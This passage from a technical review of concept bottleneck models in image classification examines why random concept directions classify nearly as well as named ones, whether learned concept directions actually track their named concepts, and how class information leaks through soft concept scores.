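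- The original classifier is linear up to the softmax.
- The concept scores are c = σ(Pz), where P is a random matrix with k ≥ m rows and normally distributed entries, and σ is an invertible function such as tanh.

Undoing σ gives σ⁻¹(c) = PUs. The matrix PU has k rows and m columns, and its columns are independent with probability 1, so its pseudoinverse recovers s. Multiplying by U then gives back the features:

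z = U (PU)⁺ σ⁻¹(c)

The original final layer can then classify each individual picture correctly, whereas the theorem of Srivastava and colleagues bounds an average error when k is below d.

In the earlier example where the third feature was always −2.5 times the first, the features filled only a plane, so m was 2. Suppose we score pictures along two arbitrary directions, (0.5, −0.5, 0.8) and (0.5, 1, 0.2). The picture with z = (0.4, 0.3, −1.0) scores −0.75 and 0.3, and the first score plus 1.5 times the second is −0.3, the original class score. The same weights recover the class score for every picture in the plane, even though they combine the two directions into (1.25, 1, 1.1) rather than the class direction (1, 1, 1). No weighted sum of the two gives (1, 1, 1), so the concept span does not contain the class direction, but this cannot be detected from the pictures that actually occur.

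Real features lie at best near a flat subspace. A more common hypothesis is that they lie near a curved surface, or manifold, of low dimension. Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to this case. It guarantees that enough random projections roughly preserve distances between points. The number needed grows in proportion to the dimension m of the surface but only with the logarithm of d.

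The number of directions needed also grows with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated distortion. For a distortion of 10% that factor is 100, so the guarantee could easily require more directions than there are features. Recovering points on a curved surface may also require a non-linear label predictor, while most post-hoc CBMs use a linear one. And if a model rounds its scores to 0 or 1, σ is no longer invertible and the exact construction fails.

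### Experiments with random words and directions

*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared attributes written by the language model GPT-3 with phrases of one to five words picked at random from the English vocabulary. On the CUB bird dataset, 512 random phrases classified as well as 512 GPT-3 attributes. With only 64 random phrases, accuracy fell sharply.

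They also tried phrases made of one to three random colours and the word "wings". When fewer phrases were used, these began to beat the random words. Nobody had matched the colours to any species, so accurate description can't be the reason. Perhaps the text vectors of phrases about wings lie along directions in which pictures of birds differ.

Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, ran a similar comparison on five datasets, using a version of CLIP with 512-dimensional vectors. The random concepts were dictionary phrases. The real concepts came from LaBo, which has a language model write descriptions of the classes and then selects a useful subset. The models had no sparsity penalty.

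| Dataset | Concepts | Random phrases | LaBo concepts | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% |

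On the three object datasets, random phrases lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points, even though 60 directions are far fewer than 512. On the birds they lowered it by almost 13 points. We would expect this from the example with the two clouds, since bird species resemble each other more than cats and lorries do. The remaining gap on CUB with 400 phrases also fits with the finding of Yan and colleagues that random phrases caught up at 512, although the two groups trained their models differently.

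However, a text encoder does not place random words in random directions, so Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the theory more directly by drawing the concept directions from a normal distribution. They scaled the directions to length one, froze them, and trained only a linear label predictor, with a penalty that encourages sparse weights. As the number of directions grew, accuracy on CIFAR-100 approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Concept sets from Broden, ConceptNet and GPT-3 did only marginally better than random sets of the same size. Results on CUB, CIFAR-10 and a synthetic collection of coloured shapes were similar.

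They also trained a linear decoder to rebuild the features from the random scores, and its error fell steadily as they added directions. The scores therefore contained the information needed for the original classification, as the algebra predicts. The real concept sets may still have measured their concepts well. A model with a perfect "yellow belly" score could have the same accuracy as one with random directions, so we can't tell the two apart by accuracy alone.

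Tapli and colleagues used two lists as concepts: 2,500 strings of 5 to 14 random letters, such as "psybxtfoxqxlw", and words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law. SAIL, a model that matches pictures with text much as CLIP does, scored how well each string or word fitted each picture. They then trained a linear layer to predict these scores from the features of a ResNet-50. With either list, the CBM classified more than 85% of ImageNet100 pictures correctly, compared with 91.3% for a linear probe. With the Roman law list, its explanation for a picture could consist of "jurisprudentes", "fifth", "record", "links" and "handle".

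The words also matter little in this set-up because SAIL's score is the dot product of a text vector and an image vector. Let T be the matrix of text vectors, and let A be the matrix that best predicts SAIL's image vector from the ResNet features z. The best linear prediction of all the scores is TA z, apart from a constant and a rescaling of each score, so every concept direction is a weighted sum of the rows of A. If the list has at least as many linearly independent text vectors as SAIL's image vector has entries, the concept directions span the same space whether the list contains Roman law terms, random letters or real visual concepts.

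Random directions classify less accurately when each class can use only a few concepts, though the drop is not always large. With about five random directions per class, Srivastava and colleagues got 25.4% accuracy on CUB, a bird dataset, using CLIP features, but 68.9% using features from a ResNet-18 already trained on CUB.

### Does a non-linear encoder help?

Tapli and colleagues propose preventing the collapse with a non-linear concept encoder. It has two linear layers separated by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They train the encoder to match SAIL's scores, then train a linear label predictor on its outputs. When training the predictor, they also use distillation, an extra training term that pulls the predictor's outputs towards those of a linear probe.

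Over ten runs each, a linear encoder performed almost the same with random strings as with real concepts. With a non-linear encoder, replacing the real concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 percentage points and made it vary more between runs. Accuracy also fell on Places365.

This shows that the non-linear model is sensitive to the list of concepts. But it classified about 85% of the pictures correctly with real concepts, so it must still have classified about 60% correctly with random strings, compared with 1% for guessing.

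The ReLU doesn't rule out a bypass either. Any number x equals max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0), so a ReLU layer with twice as many units as inputs can pass its input on unchanged. A wide enough non-linear encoder can therefore compute anything a linear one can. What it learns depends on its training target, which is still SAIL's scores. If it matched those scores perfectly for a long enough list of random strings, a linear label predictor could recover SAIL's entire image vector and classify from that.

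The 25-point drop therefore probably has to do with how well the encoder learned the scores for random strings, or with the penalty on the label predictor's weights. Some loss occurs even with real concepts. Without distillation, the linear model reached 88.0% on ImageNet100 and the non-linear one reached 82.3%.

Tapli and colleagues themselves say that models trained with distillation need further investigation for leakage, because they may encode class information from outside the declared concepts. Koh and colleagues' earlier CBMs also raise doubts, because their label predictors seemed to use information that the human labels did not contain, even though those labels were used to train the models' deep non-linear encoders.

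### Checking the concepts before training

Tapli and colleagues also suggest a way to reject irrelevant concepts before training a CBM. They standardise each concept's scores, keep the 100 highest for each picture and turn them into probabilities p₁, …, p₁₀₀ with a softmax. They then compute the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and average it over the pictures. The entropy ranges from zero, when one concept has all the probability, to log 100 (about 4.61), when all 100 have equal shares. They take a low average as a good sign because they assume that a good explanation singles out a few concepts.

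With SAIL's scores on ImageNet100, the entropy was 3.66 for real concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. Spreading the probability evenly over about 39, 90 and 96 concepts would give the same values. A variant that first averages the scores within each class gave the same ranking.

The measure works much less well with other models. With CLIP's scores, real concepts and Roman law were nearly tied on ImageNet100, at 4.479 and 4.480. With scores from FLAIR, another vision-language model, Roman law did better than the real concepts, at 4.511 against 4.545. Roman law also did better with CLIP's scores on CUB, at 4.422 against 4.456 for the human-annotated bird attributes. Tapli and colleagues' own numbers therefore don't support their claim that the separation is clear across all datasets and models, though they do advise against using one threshold for every model.

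They also tried to clean up a list that was three-quarters bird attributes and one-quarter random strings by repeatedly removing the concept whose removal lowered the entropy most. They report that 17.9% of the removed concepts were random strings, compared with 13.7% when they removed concepts at random. These figures are puzzling, because about 25% of concepts removed at random should be random strings.

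### Dividing the concepts among the branches of a tree

Wang and Paschke try to make random concepts less useful by restructuring the bottleneck. Their concept flow model replaces the single list of concepts with a decision tree, in which each branching point, or node, has its own concepts and weights. The concepts at one node might separate animals from vehicles, those at another might separate domesticated animals from wild ones, and so on down to a single class. The probability of a class is the product of the branch probabilities along the path to it, adjusted by a learned factor.

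They argue that an ordinary CBM needs a number of random concepts proportional to d to keep linearly separable classes separable. A tree with m nodes needs that many at each node, or m times as many in total. With 64 random phrases on CIFAR-10, the ordinary CBM reached 90% accuracy and a four-node tree only 75%. When each node received as many phrases as the ordinary CBM, the two performed almost equally well.

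The tree needs more random concepts because it divides them among its nodes. If every node could use the same d independent directions with its own weights, those d directions would suffice for the whole tree, since they determine the entire feature vector. Even with this division, a tree with 400 random phrases reached 64.9% on TinyImageNet, compared with 70.8% for real concepts.

Wang and Paschke use the accuracy gap between real and random concepts to measure how much a model relies on meaning. On CIFAR-10 this gap was about 15 points for the tree (91.6% against 76.5%) and less than two for LaBo. But they chose the tree's real concepts with a regression that finds those most useful for predicting the class, and they do not seem to have selected the random phrases this way. In a separate test with slightly different settings, real concepts picked at random gave 81.3% on CIFAR-10, while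 those picked by the regression gave 92.3%. Selection may therefore explain more of the gap on this dataset than meaning does. On the birds the two seem to matter about equally. Random phrases gave 47.1%, real concepts picked at random gave 57.5%, and those picked by the regression gave 65.8%.

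## Does a concept direction measure the concept it is named after?

Accuracy doesn't show whether a direction called "striped" responds to stripes, so we have to compare the direction's scores with the true labels on the kind of pictures the classifier will be used on. If they don't agree, the concept span is only a set of directions with human names. Schmalwasser and colleagues call this agreement faithfulness and analyse two common ways of losing it: learning the directions from a different kind of picture, and learning them from labels that a vision-language model gets systematically wrong.

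### What the example pictures share

A concept direction separates pictures that show the concept from pictures that don't, so anything else that differs between the two groups can end up in it. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Explaining Explainability* with Elements, a dataset of computer-drawn objects whose shape, colour and texture they control. They trained networks on three versions of the dataset and compared the directions for "red" and "triangle" by cosine, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

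The directions for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association when every combination of shape and colour was equally common. Their cosine similarity was slightly positive when only triangles could be red. When red and triangle always occurred together, the directions were almost as similar as two directions trained for the same concept. Directions for mutually exclusive colours often had negative cosine similarity, so the direction for "red" also measured "not blue" and "not green".

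In the version of the dataset where only triangles could be red, moving the features along the "red" direction tended to raise the score of the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. Nicolson and colleagues think the network itself ignored colour, because it recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. But a network could give red some weight and still recognise them all, because red is good evidence for a triangle in this dataset.

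A concept direction can also encode where the concept appears in the example images. Examples with stripes only on the left gave a direction for "stripes on the left", at least in layers that retain spatial information.

A concept direction also depends on which pictures serve as examples without the concept. Nicolson and colleagues searched a melanoma classifier for directions corresponding to clinical signs such as irregular streaks. The linear classifiers for these signs were only 50–65% accurate when the contrast was random skin pictures, and 60–75% accurate when it was pictures that experts had marked as lacking the sign. But changing the contrast can also change what a direction means. A direction trained to separate irregular streaks from no streaks can do well by detecting streaks of any kind, and so can the direction for "regular streaks". Rulers and dark corners, which have nothing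 to do with the disease, were easier to detect than these signs, at 80–90% accuracy.

### Directions learned from a different dataset

Many post-hoc CBMs learn their directions from a separate probe dataset such as Broden. Schmalwasser and colleagues limit the resulting error with a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one kind of data and used on another:

J_task ≤ J_probe + ½d + Ω + λ

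J_probe and J_task are the average errors of the concept scores on the probe pictures and on the task's own pictures. The divergence d measures the difference between the two collections that classifiers of this kind can detect. Ω allows for the limited number of pictures, and λ is the lowest total error that a single concept classifier can achieve on the two collections.

The argument is short if we omit Ω and consider only yes-or-no classifiers. We call the learned classifier v and the best joint classifier u. They can disagree on a probe picture only if at least one of them is wrong, so the share of probe pictures on which they disagree is at most J_probe plus u's error there. By the definition of d, the share of pictures on which two such classifiers disagree can be at most ½d higher on the task pictures than on the probe pictures. On a task picture, v can be wrong only if it disagrees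 with u or u is also wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

To estimate d, they train a linear classifier, the discriminator, to tell which collection a picture came from. If its error rate is ε, then d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε). A discriminator that is wrong 45% of the time gives d = 0.2, so the concept error may grow by up to about 10 percentage points. One that is wrong 10% of the time gives d = 1.6 and allows an increase of about 80 points, so the bound is only useful when the collections are hard to tell apart.

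Schmalwasser and colleagues treat λ as negligible, reasoning that a concept means the same thing in both collections and only the pictures differ (covariate shift). But a network may need different directions to detect the same concept in different pictures, such as stripes on zebras and stripes on shirts.

The estimate's correlation with the actual change in concept error was nevertheless above 0.9 across pairs of Elements collections. It was above 0.85 for pairings of the CUB bird pictures with Broden, with concepts such as "bill" and "beak" matched by hand. These tests took the pictures with a concept from one dataset and those without it from the other, to imitate a user who lacks examples of the concept in their own data. A classifier for "beak" can then succeed in training by telling Broden from CUB, so some of the measured error may come from this shortcut rather than from any difference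 between the beaks.

### Labels from a vision-language model

We can avoid changing datasets by having a vision-language model label the task's own pictures. Its labels contain mistakes, but Schmalwasser and colleagues show that these matter only if they are related to the network's features.

Let c* be the true label of a concept, c̃ the label from the vision-language model, ĉ the score from the concept layer and fⱼ one of the network's features. For a linear concept layer trained with a standard loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight on fⱼ is proportional to the average of (ĉ − label) fⱼ over the pictures. Training on the model's labels stops where this slope is zero:

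E[(ĉ − c̃) fⱼ] = 0 for every feature j

With the true labels, the slope at the same weights would be

E[(ĉ − c*) fⱼ] = E[(ĉ − c̃) fⱼ] + E[(c̃ − c*) fⱼ] = E[(c̃ − c*) fⱼ]

The weights are also the best ones for the true labels only if the last average, of labelling error times feature, is zero for every feature. (This assumes that training reaches the optimum and puts no penalty on large weights.)

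Suppose half the pictures show water, and one feature is 1 when there is water and 0 otherwise. If the vision-language model adds 0.2 to its "boat" score whenever there is water, the average of the error times the feature is 0.1. Adding more pictures doesn't reduce this average, and the concept layer learns to give a higher boat score when there is water. If a coin toss decides for each picture whether the error is +0.2 or −0.2, the average approaches zero as the number of pictures grows, and the concept layer approaches the right weights.

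The errors of real labelling models look more like those in the water example. Schmalwasser and colleagues examined labels from CLIP, from DINOv3 (a newer image model, here paired with text) and from Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a written description. All three models' errors correlated with the network's features, both on Elements and on the 50 CUB attributes examined.

### Applying the true rule to the learned scores

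Schmalwasser and colleagues could test the concept scores directly on Elements because the true rule from concepts to classes is known. The task was to sort pictures that each show a single object into 36 classes, such as "red striped square". They compared a label predictor trained on the concept scores in the usual way with a fixed one that applied the true rule to the scores. The fixed predictor could succeed only if the score for "red" measured whether the object was red, and likewise for the other concepts.

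They also compared each learned direction with a reference direction, which they found by training on the task's pictures with true labels.

| Source of the directions | Concept accuracy | Trained predictor | True rule | Cosine with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task pictures, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Several objects, all showing the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% | 0.97 |
| Several objects, at least one showing it | 89% | 100% | 85% | 0.57 |
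| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% | 0.47 |
| Task pictures, 25% random label noise | 98% | 100% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Task pictures, CLIP labels | 56% | 99% | 54% | 0.05 |
| Task pictures, DINOv3 labels | 58% | 100% | 78% | 0.05 |
| Task pictures, Grounding DINO labels | 85% | 100% | 4% | 0.02 |

The trained predictor was almost perfect every time, so its accuracy did not reveal the failures. The directions from abstract patterns were 98% accurate on those patterns, but the true rule classified only 21% of the task pictures correctly when it used them. With Grounding DINO's labels, the true rule did little better than the 2.8% expected from guessing.

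The true rule can classify well even when concept accuracy is low. Directions from pictures in which every object showed the concept were only 70% accurate, but the true rule got 99% with them. This could happen if the scores are too low by roughly the same amount for every concept. Many concepts that are present would then score below the threshold for "present". But if the rule adds up the scores for a class's shape, colour and texture and picks the class with the highest total, its choice should stay the same, because every total drops by about the same amount.

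Grounding DINO's 85% is less impressive than it looks. If the 36 classes combine, say, three colours, three shapes and four textures, each picture shows three of ten concepts, so always answering "absent" would be right 70% of the time. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that Grounding DINO often failed to detect the concepts. They attribute this to the pictures, which show plain shapes on white backgrounds and look nothing like the photographs it was trained on. So the 4% may not be good evidence about its labels for photographs.

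They also suggest ranking labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the features, where a weaker correlation is better. Grounding DINO ranks best, with an average correlation of 0.142, followed by CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155. The true rule reverses this order. The differences in correlation are small, and correlation ignores the size of the errors, so a model can rank well while making large errors.

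The 98% result with random noise fits the theory, though not quite for the reason given. Flipping a label makes it too low where the concept is present and too high where it is absent, so the errors do depend on the concept, and therefore on any features that encode it. But with a quarter of the labels flipped, the average label is still higher where the concept is present (0.75) than where it is absent (0.25). A layer trained on these labels therefore learns scores that are closer together but still in the right order.

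### Different directions can give the same scores

The directions learned with noisy labels had a cosine of 0.02 with the reference directions, about what we would expect for unrelated vectors, so it is unclear how they could measure the same concepts.

When the features don't fill the whole space, many directions give the same scores. Take the earlier example in which the third feature is always −2.5 times the first, and suppose the second feature is the concept. The direction (0, 1, 0) reads it off. So does (25, 1, 10), because

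25z₁ + z₂ + 10z₃ = 25z₁ + z₂ − 25z₁ = z₂

The two directions give every picture the same score, even though the cosine between them is about 0.04. The scores match because the directions differ by a vector that is perpendicular to all the features that occur. Real features usually vary a little in every direction, which makes the scores similar but not identical.

The label noise probably did not change the directions. With enough pictures, flipping a quarter of the labels in a least-squares linear fit halves the length of the learned vector without changing its direction. In the table, all four sets of directions trained on noisy or machine-made labels have cosines of 0.05 or less, whether or not the true rule works with them. They were trained with different methods from the reference directions, which may explain more of the low cosines than the labels do.

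This complicates the geometric question, because a class difference of (0, 1, 0) is not in the span of (25, 1, 10). To get an answer that doesn't depend on which direction training found, we should first project all the directions onto the subspace that the features fill. In the example, this turns (25, 1, 10) into (0, 1, 0).

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) learned directions for 32 objects and parts twice, once from the scene collection ADE20K and once from Pascal, both annotated photo collections in Broden. Each set of directions worked well on pictures from its own collection, scoring a picture with the concept higher than one without it 92% of the time for ADE20K and 88% for Pascal. But the average cosine between a concept's two directions was only about 0.08, and for "rock" it was slightly negative.

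Ramaswamy and colleagues took the low cosines as evidence that the choice of probe dataset changes the explanation, and pointed out that dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of those from ADE20K. The low cosines alone don't prove this, since the two "rock" directions might still give similar scores to the same pictures. Their other comparison avoids this problem because they used true object labels, not directions, to predict the network's output. The most important objects for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal. They recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data.

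### Evidence from photographs

Yun, Bhalla and colleagues (2022), in *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?*, ran roughly the reverse of the fixed-rule test. They trained a linear label predictor on CLIP's scores for the CUB bird attributes, then gave it the true attribute labels instead. Its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 8.0%, though it should have risen if CLIP's scores measured the attributes they are named after. A predictor trained on the true labels reached 98.0%. Accuracy fell similarly for two other vision-language models, ViLT and ALBEF.

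When they replaced only the scores of attributes that were present and kept CLIP's scores for the rest, accuracy was 32.9%. The predictor had evidently relied on CLIP's scores for attributes the bird didn't have. Its weights are further evidence of this, since only 37.6% of the attributes with the largest weights for a species belonged to that species, compared with 96.5% for the predictor trained on true labels.

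Part of the fall to 8.0% may have occurred because a predictor fitted to the range of CLIP's scores performs poorly when given zeros and ones. Koh and colleagues had avoided this problem by using percentiles of the training scores. But replacing the scores with zeros and ones helped on MIT-States, a collection of pictures with labels such as "ripe apple", where the best accuracy on combinations missing from the training data rose from 27.9% to 66.0%. Yun and colleagues suggest that this task is easier because each class depends on only two concepts.

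*Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts* (Zang, 2024) reaches a more favourable conclusion and attributes the conflict partly to how researchers choose their concepts. A model can match a phrase like "spiky durian" by recognising the fruit and ignoring the spikes, so Zang uses general phrases such as "spiky" and selects them by how informative they are in both pictures and text. Human judges found that the selected concepts described the objects accurately. This suggests that the 8.0% doesn't apply to every list of concepts, although a model can describe an object well without having a direction that tracks each concept separately.

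Some concepts may be hard to read from a network's features. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers for the Broden and CUB concepts on the features of a ResNet-18 and compared them with classifiers for the classes those concepts are supposed to explain. They used normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the right pictures first, adjusted for differences in how common the concepts and classes are. The median was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for scene classes, and 2.3% for CUB's bird attributes and 65.9% for bird species.

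The adjustment makes these figures look worse than the classifiers are. For the birds, it is calculated as if only one picture in 200 showed the attribute. A classifier that finds 90% of those pictures and wrongly flags 10% of the others would then be right about only 4% of the pictures it flags. The comparison also favours the classes, because the networks were trained to recognise them, while the concept classifiers had to use features trained for another purpose.

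Still, the network recognised bathrooms (43.3%) better than the linear classifiers recognised toilets (39.9%), showers (18.8%) or bathtubs (11.1%). Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt that a network can be recognising a class through concepts that are harder to learn than the class itself, and advise using only concepts that are easier to learn. Their doubt isn't a proof, because a network can combine several unreliable cues into a reliable answer. But a direction that detects toilets poorly may get much of its accuracy from the tiles and mirrors around the toilet, which would make its name misleading.

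Checking this for each concept would require photographs with complete and correct concept labels, which hardly exist. Yun and colleagues note that an apple in a picture labelled "red apple" may also be ripe and round, though nobody recorded it, so they tested the concepts indirectly, through a label predictor. CUB's human labels are noisy, so an apparent error by CLIP may be an error in the label. We can be sure which of the two is wrong only on drawings like those in Elements.

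## How does unnamed information pass through a named concept score?

Leakage can occur even when a score predicts its concept perfectly. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that such a score may encode more than that concept.

Suppose half the birds in a collection have a yellow belly, and the belly has nothing to do with the class, so all four combinations are equally common. A model gives them these scores for "yellow belly":

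| Yellow belly | Class | Score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| present | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| absent | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| absent | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The rounded score is always correct about the belly, but it doesn't help predict the class. Half the birds with each rounded value belong to class 1, so a label predictor that receives only this value gets 50% right. With the soft score, a single threshold at 0.85 gets 75% right, misclassifying only the birds that score 0.2. A small decision tree gets 100% right by checking whether the soft score is above 0.5, then comparing it with 0.85 if it is and with 0.15 if it isn't.

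Concept accuracy can't reveal this leakage, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 each score falls, and the leaked class information is in the differences between scores on the same side.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In task leakage, a concept's score is more informative about the class than the concept's true label is. In inter-concept leakage, the score is more informative about another concept than the true label is. The true label is the baseline because many concepts occur together. If most birds with black wings also have black tails, a "black wings" score will predict black tails without any leakage. The score leaks only if it predicts black tails better than the true "black wings" label does.

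### Concepts that are useless for the task

In sequential training, the concept predictor learns from concept labels alone, so training does not reward it for encoding the class. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested whether this prevents leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones in the MNIST collection. The two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test pictures. Both concepts were therefore always absent, so a classifier using their true labels could do no better than guessing, or 50%.

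A small network was trained to predict the two concepts and then frozen. A second network learned to predict whether each digit was odd or even from the two concept probabilities, and it got 69% of the test digits right.

Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a concept probability varies with a picture's distance from the predictor's decision boundary. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the pictures' first principal component, the direction in which they vary most, and the "is a 5" score had a correlation of −0.67. This component alone could tell odd from even digits with 86% accuracy, so the two scores passed on approximate information about a component that was useful for the task.

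This is an extreme case, because a network that has never seen a 4 can't have learned what a 4 looks like. Its "is a 4" score is closer to the random directions discussed earlier than to a real concept. The experiment shows that leakage doesn't require a class signal, but it gives little idea of how much a well-learned concept leaks.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested a concept that does occur and is easy to learn. Their data were points in a plane, drawn from four round clouds:

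| Centre of the cloud | Concept | Class |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | present | 1 |
| (1, 1) | present | 0 |
| (1, −1) | absent | 1 |
| (−1, −2) | absent | 0 |

Knowing whether the concept is present doesn't help predict the class. The natural boundary for the concept is the horizontal axis, and a score based on this boundary rises with a point's height. From top to bottom, the clouds have heights 2, 1, −1 and −2 and belong to classes 1, 0, 1 and 0, the same pattern as in the bird example.

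Their label predictor gave each point the majority class of the three training points with the most similar concept scores. Its accuracy, averaged over 20 runs, was 85.6% with soft scores and 49.5% with rounded ones. In a variant where the concept was never present, accuracy was 98.1% with soft scores and 47.4% with rounded ones. They also repeated the digit experiment, where accuracy was 67.3% with soft scores and 50.5% with rounded ones.

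Sequential training leaks because the concept score reflects how far a point is from the boundary, even though the predictor only has to put it on the correct side. The score therefore carries information about anything that varies with this distance, including the class. Training pushes scores towards 0 and 1, but raising a 0.98 to a 0.99 barely reduces the loss, so small differences remain.

Several scores together can pass on nearly all the information in the input. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, each data point had just two features and exactly one of three concepts. Knowing the true concept allowed 74.5% accuracy in predicting the class, while a network that used the features directly reached 99.3%. A sequentially trained CBM reached 95.9%, although its concept predictor picked the right concept only 87.0% of the time. Because the concepts exclude each other, the three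 scores contain about two independent numbers, as many as there are features, and the concept layer only slightly distorted the original data.

Mahinpei and colleagues got 95.9% accuracy with raw scores. When they used a sigmoid function to squeeze the scores between 0 and 1, accuracy fell to 89.5%. The sigmoid compresses differences between points far from the boundary, which makes those differences harder for the label predictor to use. The amount of information that leaks therefore depends on both the network's design and how the concepts relate to the class.

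### Joint training rewards leakage

Joint training minimizes the class error plus λ times the concept error, so leaking class information through the concept scores can lower the total loss. The four kinds of bird show when this happens, if both errors use the standard logarithmic loss. When every yellow-bellied bird scores 0.9 and every other bird 0.1, the average concept error is 0.105. The label predictor can then do no better than chance, and the class error is 0.693. The scores in the table raise the concept error to 0.164, but they let a flexible label predictor reduce the class error almost to zero. Leaking therefore lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 12.

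A larger λ doesn't remove the incentive to leak, because the model can use smaller differences. If it changes the birds' scores from 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.99 and 0.98, and from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.02 and 0.01, the incentive remains until λ reaches about 137. But the label predictor must be more sensitive to use such small differences. In experiments by Parisini and colleagues, leakage fell as λ increased but levelled off above zero. When λ was above about 10, the models often learned the task poorly or began to leak more again.

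In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of joint training by restricting CBMs to a single concept. They trained a separate model for each of the ten concepts, using the knee x-rays from Koh and colleagues' study. The table gives the root mean square error of the predicted arthritis grade, so lower is better. The last row is for a predictor that receives the true concept labels.

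| Model | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept labels | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A joint model with any one of the ten concepts did almost as well as one with all ten, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that there was no real bottleneck. The severity grade is a single number, so one continuous score can encode nearly all the information about it.

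They considered the sequential models about as good as the true labels. But the sequential models had a lower error for nine of the ten concepts and the same error for the tenth. The differences were as large as 0.09, while the standard deviation between training runs was below 0.01. This suggests that the sequential models also leaked, as we would expect from the digit experiment.

Joint training can also make concept scores less accurate. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained bird models in which each concept score came from a small patch of the picture. Without the class loss, a linear classifier identified the species from the concept scores with 43% accuracy, and concept accuracy was 90.4%. Adding the class loss raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%. The scores evidently gained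 some of the class information by becoming less accurate, rather than through small differences between correct scores.

### When the named concepts are not enough

The incentive to leak is stronger when the true concept labels can't determine the class. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this with three independent random numbers, x, y and z. Each concept was whether one of these numbers is positive, and a case belonged to class 1 if at least two were. They then gave a jointly trained CBM only the concepts for x and y. These two agree half the time, which settles the class. The rest of the time it depends on z, so the true labels allow 75% accuracy. (Mahinpei and colleagues put the ceiling at about 83%, but their own predictor, trained on the true labels, reached 75%.)

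The CBM was right more than 90% of the time when λ was 0.1 or less. Its AUC, the probability that a random case from class 1 gets a higher score than a random case from class 0, was 0.999, compared with 0.875 for the true labels. The missing information had leaked into the two named scores, each of which predicted whether z was positive with an AUC of about 0.75. Without leakage this would have been 0.5, since z is independent of x and y.

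They then added a third, unlabelled score, hoping it would represent the missing concept, z. Its AUC for z averaged 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 between runs, and they concluded that it did not consistently represent z. But an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, since the score is just reversed, and the large spread suggests that some runs were near 0 and others near 1. The extra score may therefore have captured z in many runs. The scores for x and y still predicted z with an AUC of nearly 0.7, so the extra score did not stop the leakage.

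Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five datasets and trained models on each with three levels of λ. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of the 15 comparisons. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that incomplete concept sets are the normal case, because labels are expensive and it is hard to predict which concepts a task will need. For example, a model without the concept "scales" may have trouble recognising reptiles.

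A complete set of concepts can also be insufficient if the label predictor is too simple for the true rule. Suppose an animal belongs to class 1 when it has exactly one of two markings. The true labels determine the class, but a linear predictor can get at most 75% right from them if the four combinations are equally common. Training can get round this by adjusting the scores:

| First marking | Second marking | Class | First score | Second score | Sum |
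|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| present | absent | 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.40 |
| absent | present | 1 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| present | present | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

Every score is still on the correct side of 0.5, but a linear predictor that predicts class 1 when the sum is above 1.3 is now always right. The first score alone reveals both the second marking (inter-concept leakage) and the class (task leakage). The concept predictor has computed the part of the rule that the label predictor couldn't. Parisini and colleagues compared linear label predictors on tasks with linear and non-linear rules, and found more leakage for the non-linear rules in seven of nine comparisons.

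### Correlated concepts

If black wings and black tails usually occur together in the training pictures, a model can improve its "black wings" score by also using the tail. A bird with black wings and a black tail then gets a higher score than one with only black wings. The score therefore contains information about the tail that the true "black wings" label lacks. If the tail helps to identify the species, this is also task leakage.

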